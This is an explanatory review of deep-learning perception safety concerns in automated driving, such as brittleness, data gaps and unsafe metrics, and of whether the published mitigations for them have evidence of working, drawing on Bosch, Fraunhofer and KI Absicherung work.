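# Do the mitigations listed against deep-learning perception safety concerns work?

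## What are deep-learning safety concerns, and how does a perception error become a hazard?

A deep neural network is a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which engineers tune on examples instead of writing rules by hand. Vehicle makers use these networks for perception, the step that turns camera pixels or radar and laser returns into a description of the road, such as where the lanes run, what the signs mean and whether someone is stepping off the kerb. Handwritten rules would not be enough because, as *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (Willers, Sudholt and colleagues, 2020) points out, no engineer can specify every way a pedestrian may look to a camera. However, a network sometimes gives a wrong answer even when none of its parts has failed.

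Willers and colleagues, four engineers at the German supplier Bosch, called the underlying causes of such answers "safety concerns". A concern can be a property of the network (a small change in the image changes the answer), of its data (too few wheelchair users in the training pictures) or of its evaluation (a test score that ignores whether a missed person stood in the car's path). Engineers have since proposed many remedies for these concerns, called mitigations. Whether a mitigation protects anyone depends on how a concern leads to a collision, which is easiest to follow in a single system.

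### A pedestrian detector at work

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes an emergency-braking system for pedestrians that runs only in a driving simulator. The system's code and data are public. Its operational design domain, the conditions in which a system is designed to work, is deliberately simple. It covers a rural single-lane road in clear daylight, with a top speed of 70 km/h and never more than one pedestrian.

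To get training data, the team first scripted 4,928 scenes in which one of eight simulated people crosses the road or walks along it, and recorded ten images a second. For each image, a script used the pedestrian's true position from the simulator to draw a bounding box, a tight upright rectangle around the person. For real road images, people usually draw these boxes by hand. The training procedure compares the network's boxes with the true ones and adjusts the weights to shrink the average difference. The development data included only three of the eight figures, all adults. The one child appears only in the final verification set, so the network was tested on a body shape that was not in its training data.

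The trained network takes an image and returns boxes, each with a confidence score between 0 and 1. Engineers choose a threshold, and the system discards every box that scores below it. Borg and colleagues chose 0.448 to hold false alarms on the development data to about one per thousand images. That choice also determined how many pedestrians the detector missed, and the team set a separate requirement that it miss no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres.

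In the simulated car, a radar tracks objects ahead and calculates the time to collision. When that time drops below four seconds, the software passes the latest camera image to the network. If the network detects a pedestrian, two checks follow, one for images unlike the training data and one for physically implausible detections. If neither finds a problem, the car brakes at full force.

### Counting a detector's errors

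A miss, or false negative, is a real object that the detector fails to report. A false alarm, or false positive, is a reported object that does not exist. To tell a hit from a false alarm, engineers need a rule for when a predicted box counts as having found an object. They usually use intersection over union, which is the area that the predicted and true boxes share, divided by the total area that they cover together.

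If a pedestrian's true box is 50 pixels wide and 100 tall, a predicted box of the same size placed 10 pixels too far to the right shares 4,000 pixels with it. The two boxes cover 6,000 pixels in total, so their overlap is 0.67. If the prediction is 20 pixels off, the overlap falls to 3,000 out of 7,000, or 0.43. With the common cut-off of 0.5, the first prediction is a hit and the second a false alarm, though both boxes lie on the same pedestrian. Standard scoring would also record the pedestrian as missed in the second case, because no box matched. Borg and colleagues count a miss only where the network returns no box at all. They show two predictions with overlaps of 0.3 and 0.4 that score as false alarms, and say that braking would have been right in both cases had the person been on a collision course.

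Suppose a test set holds four pedestrians and the detector returns five boxes, ranked by confidence. At each rank, precision is the share of boxes so far that are hits, and recall is the share of the four pedestrians found.

| Box | Confidence | Overlap | Result | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.90 | hit | 1/1 | 1/4 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.80 | hit | 2/2 | 2/4 |
| C | 0.70 | 0 (a traffic cone) | false alarm | 2/3 | 2/4 |
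| D | 0.60 | 0.67 | hit | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| E | 0.30 | 0.43 | false alarm | 3/5 | 3/4 |

At a threshold of 0.448, the system reports boxes A to D, finding three of the four pedestrians, with one false alarm. Raising the threshold to 0.8 removes the false alarm, but the system then misses a second pedestrian. Average precision summarizes the whole ranking in one number. It is the sum of the precision at each hit, with zero for any pedestrian the detector never found, divided by the number of pedestrians. Here it is (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) / 4, or about 0.69. Mean average precision, which most detection papers report, averages this over object classes such as cars and cyclists, and on some benchmarks over several overlap cut-offs too.

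Average precision combines results across all thresholds, which makes it useful for comparing networks. But a vehicle has to run at one threshold, so average precision doesn't describe how any particular vehicle performs. It also doesn't account for which people the network missed. Willers and colleagues give the example of a car at 30 km/h that fails to detect a pedestrian 500 metres away. This miss would almost certainly have no consequence, yet the usual measures count it the same as missing someone directly in front of the car.

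### Why ISO 26262 does not cover a network that is simply wrong

The car industry's main safety standard for electronics is ISO 26262, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) first published in 2011. It covers functional safety, the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning behaviour. Malfunctioning means a failure or a departure from what the designers intended, so the standard covers both a corroded camera connector and a programming error that swaps two coordinates. Koopman and Widen (2024) note in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that this approach is based on the premise that a system that perfectly carries out its design intent will be safe.

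A detector can violate that premise without malfunctioning. Even when the image arrives intact, the chip multiplies every weight correctly and the software runs as written, the detector may give a woman in a dark coat a confidence of 0.41 and miss her because the threshold is 0.448. Adding a second, identical computer, a classic safeguard against hardware failure, would not help because it would also compute 0.41.

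ISO addressed this gap with a companion standard, ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). ISO (2022) states that the older series "assumes that the intended functionality is safe", and lists among the remaining dangers a function's inability to perceive its environment correctly, which it considers especially relevant to machine learning. A missed pedestrian could still be called a fault, because designers intend the network to find every pedestrian. ISO concedes that someone might read these weaknesses as systematic faults, but answers that they call for different measures.

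### From concern to hazard

In ISO 21448, a hazard begins with a functional insufficiency, which is either a gap in the specification or a limit on what the technology can do. When a specific circumstance of the driving scene, called a triggering condition, activates the insufficiency, the component produces a wrong output, called an output insufficiency. *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (2024) gives missed objects and ghost objects as examples. Alone or together with the errors of other components, the wrong output contributes to hazardous behaviour of the whole vehicle. That behaviour causes harm only if it occurs in a scene where it can injure someone and nobody can regain control in time.

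Safety concerns add a step at the start of this chain. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) defines a concern as the source of a functional insufficiency in a deep neural network. In its first example, someone places an adversarial patch, a pattern computed to mislead a network, in a scene with a stop sign. The concern is the network's brittleness, which causes a functional insufficiency in that the network misreads signs when such patterns are present. The patch is the triggering condition, the missed sign is the output insufficiency, and the car driving on through the junction is the hazardous behaviour. The example shows the mechanism well but does not fit neatly within ISO 21448, which excludes cybersecurity threats because a separate standard covers attacks on vehicles.

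The second example involves no attacker. The car meets a sign that requires it to stop but resembles nothing in the training data, and the network fails to recognise it. The safety concern is the missing training data. Whether a hazard follows depends on the mistake. If the network takes the sign for another one that also requires stopping, the car stops and no harm is done.

A network can therefore fail without causing a hazard. In the simulated braking system, a four-second warning at 70 km/h begins about 78 metres from a stationary pedestrian. Hard braking at 8 metres per second squared would stop the car in about 24 metres, so the detector has about 2.8 seconds, or 28 images, to find the pedestrian before it is too late to stop, ignoring any delay in the brakes. If it misses the pedestrian in the first twenty images, the car can still stop in time. Willers and colleagues likewise note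 that object tracking can bridge one missed frame, but that a miss over several consecutive frames is much more serious.

In *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), the triggering condition for a miss includes both the missed object and whatever hid it, such as bad weather or an unusual appearance, so fog on an empty road is not a triggering condition.

The last link, human control, differs between the two kinds of error. Borg and colleagues rated a missed pedestrian as the more severe hazard but a controllable one, because the driver can still brake. They rated braking for an object that isn't there as severe and almost uncontrollable, because no driver could counteract it in time. In a robotaxi, a missed pedestrian is no longer controllable in this way, because there is no driver to brake.

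Errors can also arise downstream of the detector. Koopman and Widen recount a robotaxi that ran into the back of an articulated bus. Its software had detected the rear half of the bus, but the tracking system followed the front half and disregarded the rear. No detector score would have revealed this error, because the detector had worked correctly. In another case, a different vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi, which struck her, stopped, lost track of her, and then pulled over with her underneath. In both accounts the software misinterpreted the scene, and Koopman and Widen mention no broken part.

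*On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) criticises the definitions of hazardous behaviour and functional insufficiency as circular. Hazardous behaviour is defined as what functional insufficiencies cause when something triggers them, and a functional insufficiency as a limitation that contributes to hazardous behaviour. ISO partly avoids this by calling a weakness "potential" until someone has established its link to the vehicle's behaviour. Until then, a network that misreads blurred images has only a potential insufficiency, and a mitigation that fixes the misreading removes a hazard only if the misreading could have led to one.

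### Nine concerns, then fourteen

Willers and colleagues listed nine concerns in 2020:

1. Data distribution is not a good approximation of the real world: the collected images omit or under-represent conditions that the vehicle will meet.
2. Distributional shift over time: the road changes after training, for instance when new kinds of vehicle appear.
3. Incomprehensible behaviour: engineers cannot trace how the network gets from pixels to answer, which makes the causes of failures hard to find.
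4. Unknown behaviour in rare critical situations: some dangerous scenes occur so seldom that no feasible amount of test driving would capture them by chance.
5. Unreliable confidence information: the network can attach a high score to a wrong answer, above all on inputs far from its training data.
6. Brittleness: noise, weather, a rotation or a deliberately crafted pattern can change the answer.
7. Inadequate separation of test and training data: near-identical frames land in both sets, or developers tune on the test set, and the measured performance comes out too high.
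8. Dependence on labelling quality: wrong labels distort the training and the test results alike.
9. Insufficient consideration of safety in metrics: average scores weigh a harmless miss the same as a deadly one.

Some of the same Bosch engineers worked on the 2024 paper, which refined the list to fourteen concerns and grouped them into four categories by origin.

| Category | Concerns |
|---|---|
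| Open-world context | limits on specifying the operational design domain; insufficient coverage of it; distributional shift over time |
| Data and data set preparation | leakage between data sets; poor labels; data biases; mismatch between development data and the road |
| Network characteristics | side effects of model-building choices; difficulty of quantifying uncertainty; brittleness; incomprehensibility |
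| Analysis and evaluation | misalignment of intention, specification and implementation; evaluation that ignores safety; unknown predictions in rare cases |

Abrecht and colleagues split the first of the old concerns into four, which accounts for most of the growth. Two concerns are new, the model-building choices and the misalignment. They admit that some concerns overlap. They organise the field by concern instead of by error because the same error, such as a missed stop sign, can have different triggers that need different remedies.

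Some of the listed safety concerns cause perception errors, and others lead engineers to underestimate them. Brittleness, for example, can make a car miss a pedestrian. Leakage between training and test data makes engineers overestimate the network, so they may release one that misses more pedestrians than they believe. A remedy for brittleness should therefore reduce misses on the road, while a remedy for leakage at first only produces a lower, more accurate test score. Willers and colleagues nonetheless matched both kinds of concern with mitigations in a single table.

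## How were mitigations matched to concerns, and on what grounds?

Safety engineers have long worked from tables that pair a problem with recommended methods. IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, has such tables in its annexes, and ISO 26262 expects car makers to apply established software practices. In *Hardening of Artificial Neural Networks for Use in Safety-Critical Applications*, Adler, Akram and colleagues (2019) wanted a similar catalogue for neural networks, listing methods whose use would justify more confidence that failures had become rarer. Software engineers took about fifty years to learn which practices deserve that confidence. Neural networks had no comparable record, so the value of pairing a method with a problem depends on the reasons behind it.

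### Nine concerns, ten approaches, 24 links

Willers and colleagues discuss ten mitigation approaches, usually naming the concerns each one helps with, and then list the pairs of approaches and concerns in a table. They describe no procedure for choosing the pairs, such as a trial or a vote among experts, so their discussion of each approach is the only support for its links to concerns. The table below rearranges theirs to give each approach one row. Its last column groups the approaches, which Willers and colleagues do not do.

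| Mitigation approach | Concerns that Willers and colleagues link to it | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Justified strategy for collecting data | unrepresentative data; rare critical situations | lower the error rate |
| Reliable confidence output | unrepresentative data; shift over time; rare critical situations; unreliable confidence; brittleness | flag errors in operation |
| Grey-box (explanation) methods | incomprehensible behaviour; unreliable confidence | inform people |
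| Threat models and defences against adversarial examples | brittleness | lower the error rate |
| Testing | unrepresentative data; rare critical situations; unreliable confidence; brittleness | inform people |
| Deep analysis of test results | unrepresentative data; rare critical situations; brittleness | inform people |
| Rules for separating training and test data | inadequate separation of the two | inform people |
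| Labelling guidelines | unrepresentative data; labelling quality | lower the error rate |
| Evaluating performance with respect to safety | metrics that ignore safety | inform people |
| Continuous learning and updating | shift over time; rare critical situations; brittleness | lower the error rate |

Of the 90 possible pairings of a mitigation with a concern, Willers and colleagues marked 24. They matched reliable confidence output to five of the nine concerns, more than any other mitigation. Unrepresentative data, rare critical situations and brittleness have five mitigations each, while four concerns have only one. Incomprehensible behaviour, one of those four, is matched only to a family of "grey-box" methods, which expose part of a network's workings, for instance by marking the pixels that most influenced an answer.

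Confidence output appears so often because it is so general. A new kind of vehicle, heavy snow and a freak accident scene can all give the network an image that it handles badly. If the network reliably gave low confidence for such images, the car could respond without knowing the cause. This argument is plausible, but Willers and colleagues do not spell it out. They discuss how to obtain trustworthy confidence values and how to measure them, and leave readers to work out the links to the other four concerns.

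For three other approaches, the table lists one more concern than the discussion does. Willers and colleagues write that deep analysis of test results can help with rare situations and brittleness, and their table adds unrepresentative data. In the table, they also add unreliable confidence for testing and brittleness for updating. They may have thought these links too obvious to explain, but an engineer who works from the table alone cannot tell which links have an argument behind them.

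### What a mitigation can do to an error

The detector scores the woman in the dark coat at 0.41, below its threshold of 0.448, so it misses her. Engineers could add many pictures of people in dark clothes to the training data, and the retrained network might score her at 0.6, so that the car brakes. They could instead keep the network and have it output an uncertainty estimate, so that the car slows down or relies more on its radar when uncertainty is high for an image like this one. Or they could run a test and learn that the network often misses people in dark coats, which would help her only if someone then changed the network or the car.

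The last column of the table sorts the ten approaches by these effects. Four approaches, with eight of the 24 links, can lower the error rate. One, with five links, can flag errors in operation. The other five, with eleven links, have no direct effect beyond informing people.

Engineers need information to address some concerns, such as leakage between training and test data, but brittleness calls for more. Suppose a network misses pedestrians in fog. Testing would expose the weakness, and analysis might show that the misses cluster in foggy scenes. Confidence output might warn the car. The entry on adversarial defences is about attackers, so it offers little against fog. In updating, the manufacturer collects new images from the field, retrains and checks the network offline, and installs the new version over the air or in a workshop. Of these five mitigations, only updating puts a network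 that handles fog better into the car, yet Willers and colleagues do not mention brittleness when they discuss it.

Some approaches fit more than one label. Rules for collecting and labelling data shape the test set as well as the training set, so they also inform people. Willers and colleagues also mention defences that detect adversarial inputs instead of resisting them, which would count as flagging.

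Flagging helps only if the vehicle can respond to the flag. Willers and colleagues say it could give more weight to parallel sources of information, start an emergency manoeuvre, or hand over to the driver. They concede that confidence information may not help solve the perception problem itself, but they value it because it makes a safety case possible, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe.

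### Links drawn from published work

Willers and colleagues cite experiments for a few of the 24 links. One study compares techniques for making a network's stated confidence match how often it is right. For adversarial defences, they cite a series of published attacks and defences in which three kinds of defence looked good at first and then failed against new attacks. Two other kinds survived, and Willers and colleagues consider them effective "to at least a certain degree". These experiments show that a method achieves its immediate aim, such as correcting confidence values, but Willers and colleagues report no case in which a mitigation led a vehicle to miss fewer people.

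Other links between mitigations and concerns have no experiment behind them, though some don't need one. Keeping consecutive frames in the same data set removes one source of inflated scores almost by definition. The case for safety-weighted evaluation rests on examples, such as the missed pedestrian 500 metres away. According to the paper, grey-box methods still need evidence that their explanations are trustworthy.

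Adler and colleagues, most of them at the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering in Germany, worked more systematically by doing a mapping study, which classifies and counts the publications in a field. In September 2018, they searched Scopus, a database of peer-reviewed work, and found 885 papers on neural networks and safety. Pairs of researchers screened these, mostly by title, and kept 185. After checking the full texts, the team kept 43. It dropped 28 papers because it could not obtain the full text.

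The team extracted ten challenges and 54 methods from the 43 papers. Several challenges, such as interpretability and appropriately distributed training data, resemble the Bosch concerns. Others, such as getting training to settle on a good solution, have no counterpart among them. The papers cover aircraft, industrial robots, medicine and mining hoists as well as road vehicles.

The study reports links taken from the papers separately from links added by the project team, which makes it unusually easy to inspect. By its count, 65 links between a method and a challenge come from the papers. The team added 14 that its members perceived while reading, so that every method would address at least one challenge. Eight of the 54 methods are linked to a challenge only by the team's judgement.

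A link from the literature means that a paper explicitly connected the method with the challenge, whether or not its authors had tested the connection. Some of these links look thin once traced back:

- Data augmentation, which enlarges a training set with altered copies of its images, has a single paper behind it. That paper is about recognising defects in the ground beneath railway tracks.
- Uncertainty quantification has links to four challenges, all from one 2017 paper that sketches a safety argument for highly automated driving.
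- Adversarial training has links from the literature to generalisation and to the assurance of safety-related properties. The link to adversarial attacks, the obvious one, came from the project team.

These examples are weak evidence about whether the methods work, because the search covered only papers that mention safety or certification in their title, abstract or keywords. It would have missed much of the research on adversarial training. But the examples do show that a filled cell in such a catalogue can mean very little.

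Adler and colleagues acknowledge as a weakness that one person coded each paper and nobody checked the extracted passages a second time, although senior experts reviewed whether the resulting links were plausible. They also say it was beyond the scope of their work to judge whether the methods address the challenges "sufficiently well". Willers and colleagues criticized them for this a few months later, writing that the effectiveness of the mapped methods remained to be shown, but their own table left that question open too.

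Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger (2020), in *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems*, held back from drawing the links at all. The three engineers, from the supplier Valeo and from Volkswagen, describe five weaknesses of deep networks:

- lack of generalisation, when the data differ from the training data;
- lack of robustness to disturbances such as dust on the lens;
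- lack of explainability;
- lack of plausibility, as when a network reports a pedestrian of impossible size;
- lack of efficiency, because a slow or bulky network competes for the car's limited computing power.

They then go through possible remedies in the order a developer would meet them, from the choice of network design and training data to monitoring on the road and maintenance. For many they give a reason and cite a result. For example, they mention that researchers report greater robustness after adversarial training, depending on the number of adversarial examples and how they are made. But they note on their diagram of weaknesses and remedies that the concrete connection between the two "remains part of future work". When new kinds of object appear on the road, the network may have to learn a new class without getting worse at the old ones. They recommend no method for this, whereas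 Willers and colleagues list updating as the remedy in their table.

Sämann and colleagues also explicitly "equate" mitigating the five weaknesses with increasing safety, an assumption the other catalogues make without stating it. Under ISO 21448, mitigating a weakness does not automatically increase safety, because the weakness counts as only potential until someone has linked it to what the vehicle does. To address this, they propose measuring each remedy, but add that researchers had hardly studied the safety metrics this would need.

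Later work did more to expand the list of mitigations than to test whether they address the concerns they are matched to. Abrecht and colleagues point to a survey by Houben and colleagues of practical methods for AI safety, which covers data, training, and verification and validation. The book containing the survey also presents new methods from the German research project Safe AI for Automated Driving. In a survey of this kind, the evidence that a method addresses a concern is whatever the original paper on that method found, usually on its own data and task.

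### Links drawn from expert judgement

Another way to match mitigations with concerns is to ask experts about one particular system. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024) describes a procedure for this and illustrates it on a driverless regional train, the subject of the German research project safe.trAIn. A team of safety, AI and railway experts first picks the concerns that apply. It breaks each concern down into goals and turns each goal into a requirement that is either met or not. Then it assigns measurements and mitigations to the requirements. If a measurement falls short, the engineers apply a mitigation and measure again until the requirement is met.

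The example is a network that marks which pixels of a camera image show the track. For the concern "lack of robustness", the team listed conditions that the train will meet, including sensor noise, bad light, dust or droplets on the lens, bad weather and partly hidden track. Real images of all these conditions are scarce, so the engineers alter ordinary images to imitate them and collect the results in one test set per condition. The requirement is

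P(Dᵢ) ≥ vᵢ for every condition i,

where Dᵢ is the test set for condition i, P is a performance score such as the overlap between predicted and true track pixels, and vᵢ is the minimum that the experts set for that condition. They are supposed to take into account how likely and how severe the condition is.

The method makes the judgement visible because somebody has to write down and defend each vᵢ. But Schnitzer and colleagues give no values for these thresholds or any others in the example, and say there is no general rule for finding them. They also report no measurements on the track detector, so the paper explains how to support a link but doesn't provide that support.

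For wrong labels, their table of ten requirements lists measures that could improve the network, such as guidelines, a knowledge test for labelers, and a search for suspicious labels. But for lack of robustness, it lists a written argument, a measurement on altered images, and a search for unknown weaknesses, none of which would make the detector more robust. Under the procedure, engineers should apply a mitigation if a score is too low, but the example does not specify one.

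For adversarial attacks, Schnitzer and colleagues ask only for a written justification approved by a team of experts. The project's risk analysis rated it extremely unlikely that somebody would craft adversarial examples to take control of the train, and they also doubt the technical benefit of hardening a network against them. The train's safety case therefore omits hardening, which Willers and colleagues list as a mitigation for brittleness.

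Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, reached the opposite conclusion for cars. They assessed each of the five weaknesses described by Sämann and colleagues with two standard procedures. The hazard analysis from ISO 26262 rates how severe an accident would be, how often the situation arises and whether anyone could still control it. The threat analysis from the automotive cybersecurity standard, ISO/SAE 21434, rates the impact of an attack and how feasible it is. One of their threats is a sticker on a vehicle that makes the network see an empty road. They rated the impact high and the feasibility medium, because the attacker has to get physically close. The resulting risk is high, and they assigned physical robustness and adversarial training as the treatment.

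The hazard analysis in this study produces goals, such as reliable detection in unfamiliar scenes, while the specific mitigations come only from the threat analysis. Even data augmentation and monitors that detect unfamiliar inputs are therefore justified as defenses against an attacker who deliberately puts a strange object in front of the car. Of the nine threats in the table, five are rated high, three medium and one low. The low-rated threat is a delay in passing results to the planning software, and the study's response is to accept the risk and only monitor it.

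A risk rating can help engineers decide which weakness to treat first, but it cannot show whether a treatment works, because it describes the danger before any treatment is applied. For example, the ratings do not show whether augmentation would help a detector see an unfamiliar object. Pavlitska and colleagues matched augmentation to that concern because they considered it a suitable method. They also call the ratings inherently subjective, and say they based them on their own judgement instead of incident data or validation by several experts.

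The disagreement over adversarial attacks may be reasonable, since an attacker has different opportunities against a train on its own track than against a car in a city. But it means that the pairing of brittleness with adversarial training applies to only some vehicles.

### Candidate arguments or a recipe?

Willers and colleagues call the approaches in their table promising and present them as possible sources of arguments and evidence for a safety case. They warn that the ten approaches differ greatly in maturity, and write that it "remains an open question when a specific safety concern is sufficiently mitigated". One reason is that many methods depend on settings with no single correct value. Another is that, in many cases, engineers cannot calculate what score on a method would be safe. They propose collecting experience and agreeing on thresholds through standards.

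The tables are useful when read this way, because a project team that goes down the list is less likely to forget a concern. Schnitzer and colleagues value the overview because it reveals concerns that no measure covers yet. But a team may assume a concern is solved because the table lists measures for it. Brittleness has five entries, which look like five layers of protection, but two of them only tell people about the problem.

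Abrecht and colleagues left mitigations out of their revised list of fourteen concerns. They explain that concerns follow from the application and the network's task, so one project can reuse another's analysis. Mitigations and their evaluation usually need a concrete system and a precise task, and must be adapted for other uses. One of their examples is combining several sensors, which can help against adversarial inputs and detections that flicker from frame to frame, and can support uncertainty estimates. A car with a single camera cannot use that mitigation.

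The revised list also covers harm done by the mitigations themselves, which the 2020 table had no place for. Abrecht and colleagues note that adversarial training can lower performance on ordinary images or weaken a network against some other disturbances. Adding data for rare cases can change how well the network handles common ones. Augmented images that do not resemble what the car's camera will see create a mismatch between training and use, which is itself one of the fourteen concerns. Abrecht and colleagues therefore ask developers to justify their choice of mitigations with evidence about possible negative effects, preferably from analysis and tests designed for the purpose.

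## What would show that a mitigation works?

Retraining the detector on pictures of people in dark clothes might make the car brake for the woman in the dark coat. But that is one pedestrian in one image, and the retraining may also lower the detector's score for a child on a scooter. Whether the retraining protects people depends on how the detector performs on the many pedestrians who weren't in its training data, and on how the car uses the detector's output.

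Ideally, engineers would measure the failure rate directly on a large, representative set of tests. Engineers from KI Absicherung (Safe AI for Automated Driving), a German research project, thought this was feasible only in trivial cases and proposed combining four categories of evidence instead. The project ran from July 2019 to June 2022 with a budget of €41 million and 24 partners, including Volkswagen, BMW and Bosch, according to *Safe AI for autonomous driving*, an announcement by Fraunhofer IAIS, the research institute that helped lead it.

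### Four categories of evidence

The most direct category of evidence is the residual failure rate, such as the share of pedestrians that the detector misses. The project's example is a test report on a detector that draws boxes around pedestrians. The report should justify how much overlap a box needs to count as a hit, and specify which misses matter, because standard scoring weighs a miss and a false alarm equally. The engineers doubted that such figures were enough on their own, because a test covers few samples compared with what a car will encounter, and networks are brittle, so good results on one set of images may not carry over to another.

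The second category, evaluation of insufficiencies, means testing for a particular weakness. For brittleness, the project's engineers proposed setting a required level of performance under each disturbance the car will meet. Schnitzer and colleagues do much the same for their train, but the engineers proposed testing on real recordings as well as altered images.

Design-time controls are measures that engineers take during development, such as using a different training method or better data. The project's engineers acknowledge that in many cases nobody can measure a direct correlation between a control and the network's performance, so the argument that it helped stays qualitative. A team can still measure how rigorously it applied the control, for instance by checking properties of the training data.

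Their example is a software tool for exploring test results. An analyst plots each pedestrian's height in pixels against how well the network detected that pedestrian. The network generally detects taller pedestrians better, but it does badly on some tall ones. When the analyst opens those images, several show people on bicycles. The analyst could then check whether the network is weak on cyclists in general. The example ends before anyone retrains the network, so it shows how to find a weakness but gives no evidence that a measure fixed one.

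This gap affects much of the catalogue, because the four approaches Willers and colleagues list that can lower the error rate mostly work through data or training. In principle, a team can isolate a measure's effect by training the network with and without it and keeping everything else the same. But training twice is expensive, and chance can still distort the comparison.

The last category is operation-time controls, which act while the car is driving. One example is a monitor that detects inputs unlike the training data. The project's engineers asked for a test report on how well the monitor separates familiar from unfamiliar images, and for proof that the data used to build it are sufficient. Another example is Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network several times with random parts switched off and treats disagreement between the outputs as uncertainty. It can also serve as this kind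 of monitor, but only if uncertainty rises on unfamiliar images, and the engineers said a team must test that assumption rigorously.

### A procedure for testing mitigations

To produce such evidence, the project set up "evidence workstreams", small teams with four roles. A method developer builds the mitigation and a data engineer looks after the images. A test engineer designs the test, and a safety engineer decides whether the result can support the safety case. They proceed as follows:

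1. The method developers and safety engineers keep a catalogue of possible mitigations for each known insufficiency and rank them.
2. The test engineer designs a test of effectiveness. The method developer and the safety engineer choose the metrics, which should reflect safety, and the data engineer checks that there are enough data to test for statistical significance.
3. The method developer implements the highest-ranked mitigations and runs the tests.
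4. If a mitigation proves effective enough, the team adds it to the system, and the safety engineer uses the test results as evidence.
5. If it does not, the team combines or tunes mitigations and tests again, or picks another from the catalogue and designs a new test. It can also change the safety requirements or add components to the system.

The catalogues in the previous section stop at the first step. The procedure improves on them because a mitigation can fail it. One weakness is that the person who built the mitigation runs the test and helps choose the metric. Another is that a team that keeps trying mitigations will eventually find one that passes by luck. If each of twenty useless mitigations has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. In the 2021 talk *Towards Safe AI for Automated Driving*, Hüger, a Volkswagen engineer, said the project was developing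 and evaluating about 80 mechanisms. A fresh test set for the final check would guard against lucky passes.

### What the tests found

The project planned to start from the risks and build a safety case on evidence, according to Mock, Scholz and colleagues (2021) in *An Integrated Approach to a Safety Argumentation for AI-Based Perception Functions*. It did not aim for a complete safety proof of any particular pedestrian detector, according to Gimm and Schicktanz (2022) in *KI Absicherung*, the final report of the German Aerospace Center. One work package was responsible for testing how effective individual measures were.

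*Schlussbericht KI-Absicherung* (Nagel, 2022), the final report of the supplier Valeo, describes one such test, which ended in a clear failure. In 2020, Valeo examined a monitor built by Bosch, a variational autoencoder, which is a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. The monitor was meant to reconstruct familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly, so that a large reconstruction error could trigger an alarm. The project's own images varied too little in weather and light to test this, so Valeo used SYNTHIA, a set of computer-generated driving scenes. It trained the autoencoder on scenes at dawn and then tested it on rain, autumn and winter nights.

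The reconstruction errors for dawn and for the other conditions overlapped too much to tell which kind of image the autoencoder had received. Five other measures of unfamiliarity did no better. Valeo also trained a network on the dawn images to label every pixel of a scene. The network's output was useless on the unfamiliar images, yet the engineers found no link between its mistakes and the reconstruction error. They concluded that they could not confirm that the monitor worked for its intended use. This is weak evidence about autoencoders in general, because it comes from one simulated data set and the engineers looked for the link by eye, in a few dozen images. But the test did change the team's view of a mitigation that was already part of a draft safety argument.

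The workstreams began in 2021, each on one concern, and Valeo provided the safety engineer for the one on brittleness. That team compared an ordinary network with one trained using AugMix, a form of data augmentation that mixes several altered versions of each image. It tested both on clean images and on images with changed brightness, random noise or motion blur. Comparing networks with and without the mitigation is the right design, but Nagel gives no scores, so a reader cannot tell how many errors AugMix prevented. Hüger's slides list "improved robustness" as a benefit of AugMix, also without a figure.

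Valeo made the final judgement using Dempster-Shafer theory, a way of calculating with incomplete evidence. An expert might assign 0.6 to "robust enough" and 0.1 to "not robust enough", and leave 0.3 open. The belief that the network is robust enough then lies between 0.6 and 0.9, and the width of that range shows how much the expert does not know. The method combines judgements on separate tests into one verdict about the whole goal. The result is useful in a safety case, but it measures how convinced the experts are, not how many pedestrians the network misses.

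The project also left one argument out of the overall safety case because no experiment supported it. In that argument, a team had worked out how Meta LRP, an explanation method, could contribute to safety.

### From a better score to fewer accidents

Even a successful test may measure something far removed from accidents. Measurable outcomes can be ranked by how close they are to accidents, and each step closer requires assuming that an improvement in one outcome carries over to the next.

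| Outcome | Example | Assumption needed to reach the next outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy measure | calibration error falls | the number moves together with the detector's errors |
| Errors on a test set | the detector misses 0.5% of pedestrians instead of 1% | the prevented errors include the dangerous ones |
| Safety-relevant errors | fewer misses of people close ahead in the car's path | the rest of the vehicle turns better detections into earlier braking |
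| Hazards in a closed-loop test | fewer collisions in simulation or on a track | the tested scenes resemble real traffic in appearance and frequency |
| Field events | fewer collisions per million kilometres | to credit the mitigation: nothing else changed in the meantime |

Calibration, the agreement between a network's stated confidence and how often it is right, shows how the first assumption can fail. A common way to improve it, temperature scaling, divides the network's raw scores by one constant before converting them to confidences. The boxes stay in the same order, so average precision does not change. If the engineers adjust the threshold to match, the detector misses exactly the same people. The detector itself is no better, though the new confidences may still help a component that relies on them.

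A mitigation can also reduce total errors on a test set while increasing the dangerous ones. Suppose a detector misses 100 people, of whom 90 are far away and 10 are in the car's path. After a mitigation, it misses 45 far away and 12 in the path. Total misses fall by 43%, but dangerous misses rise by 20%. Safety-weighted metrics, which account for factors such as distance and speed, are designed to expose such cases.

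Whether safety-relevant errors lead to a hazard depends on their timing. The simulated car has 28 images in which to detect a pedestrian before it is too late to stop. Removing scattered single-image misses may therefore not change the outcome of any encounter, while preventing a rare run of 28 consecutive misses could save a life and barely change the average miss rate.

KI Absicherung took emergency braking for pedestrians as its use case, so it could have measured this effect, but Nagel writes that the project's tests mainly concerned detection in the flat camera image. To brake correctly, a car also has to estimate the pedestrian's distance, predict the pedestrian's path and compare that path with its own. The project largely ignored these steps, so the engineers had to assume fictional algorithms for them when they studied what the results meant for the whole braking function.

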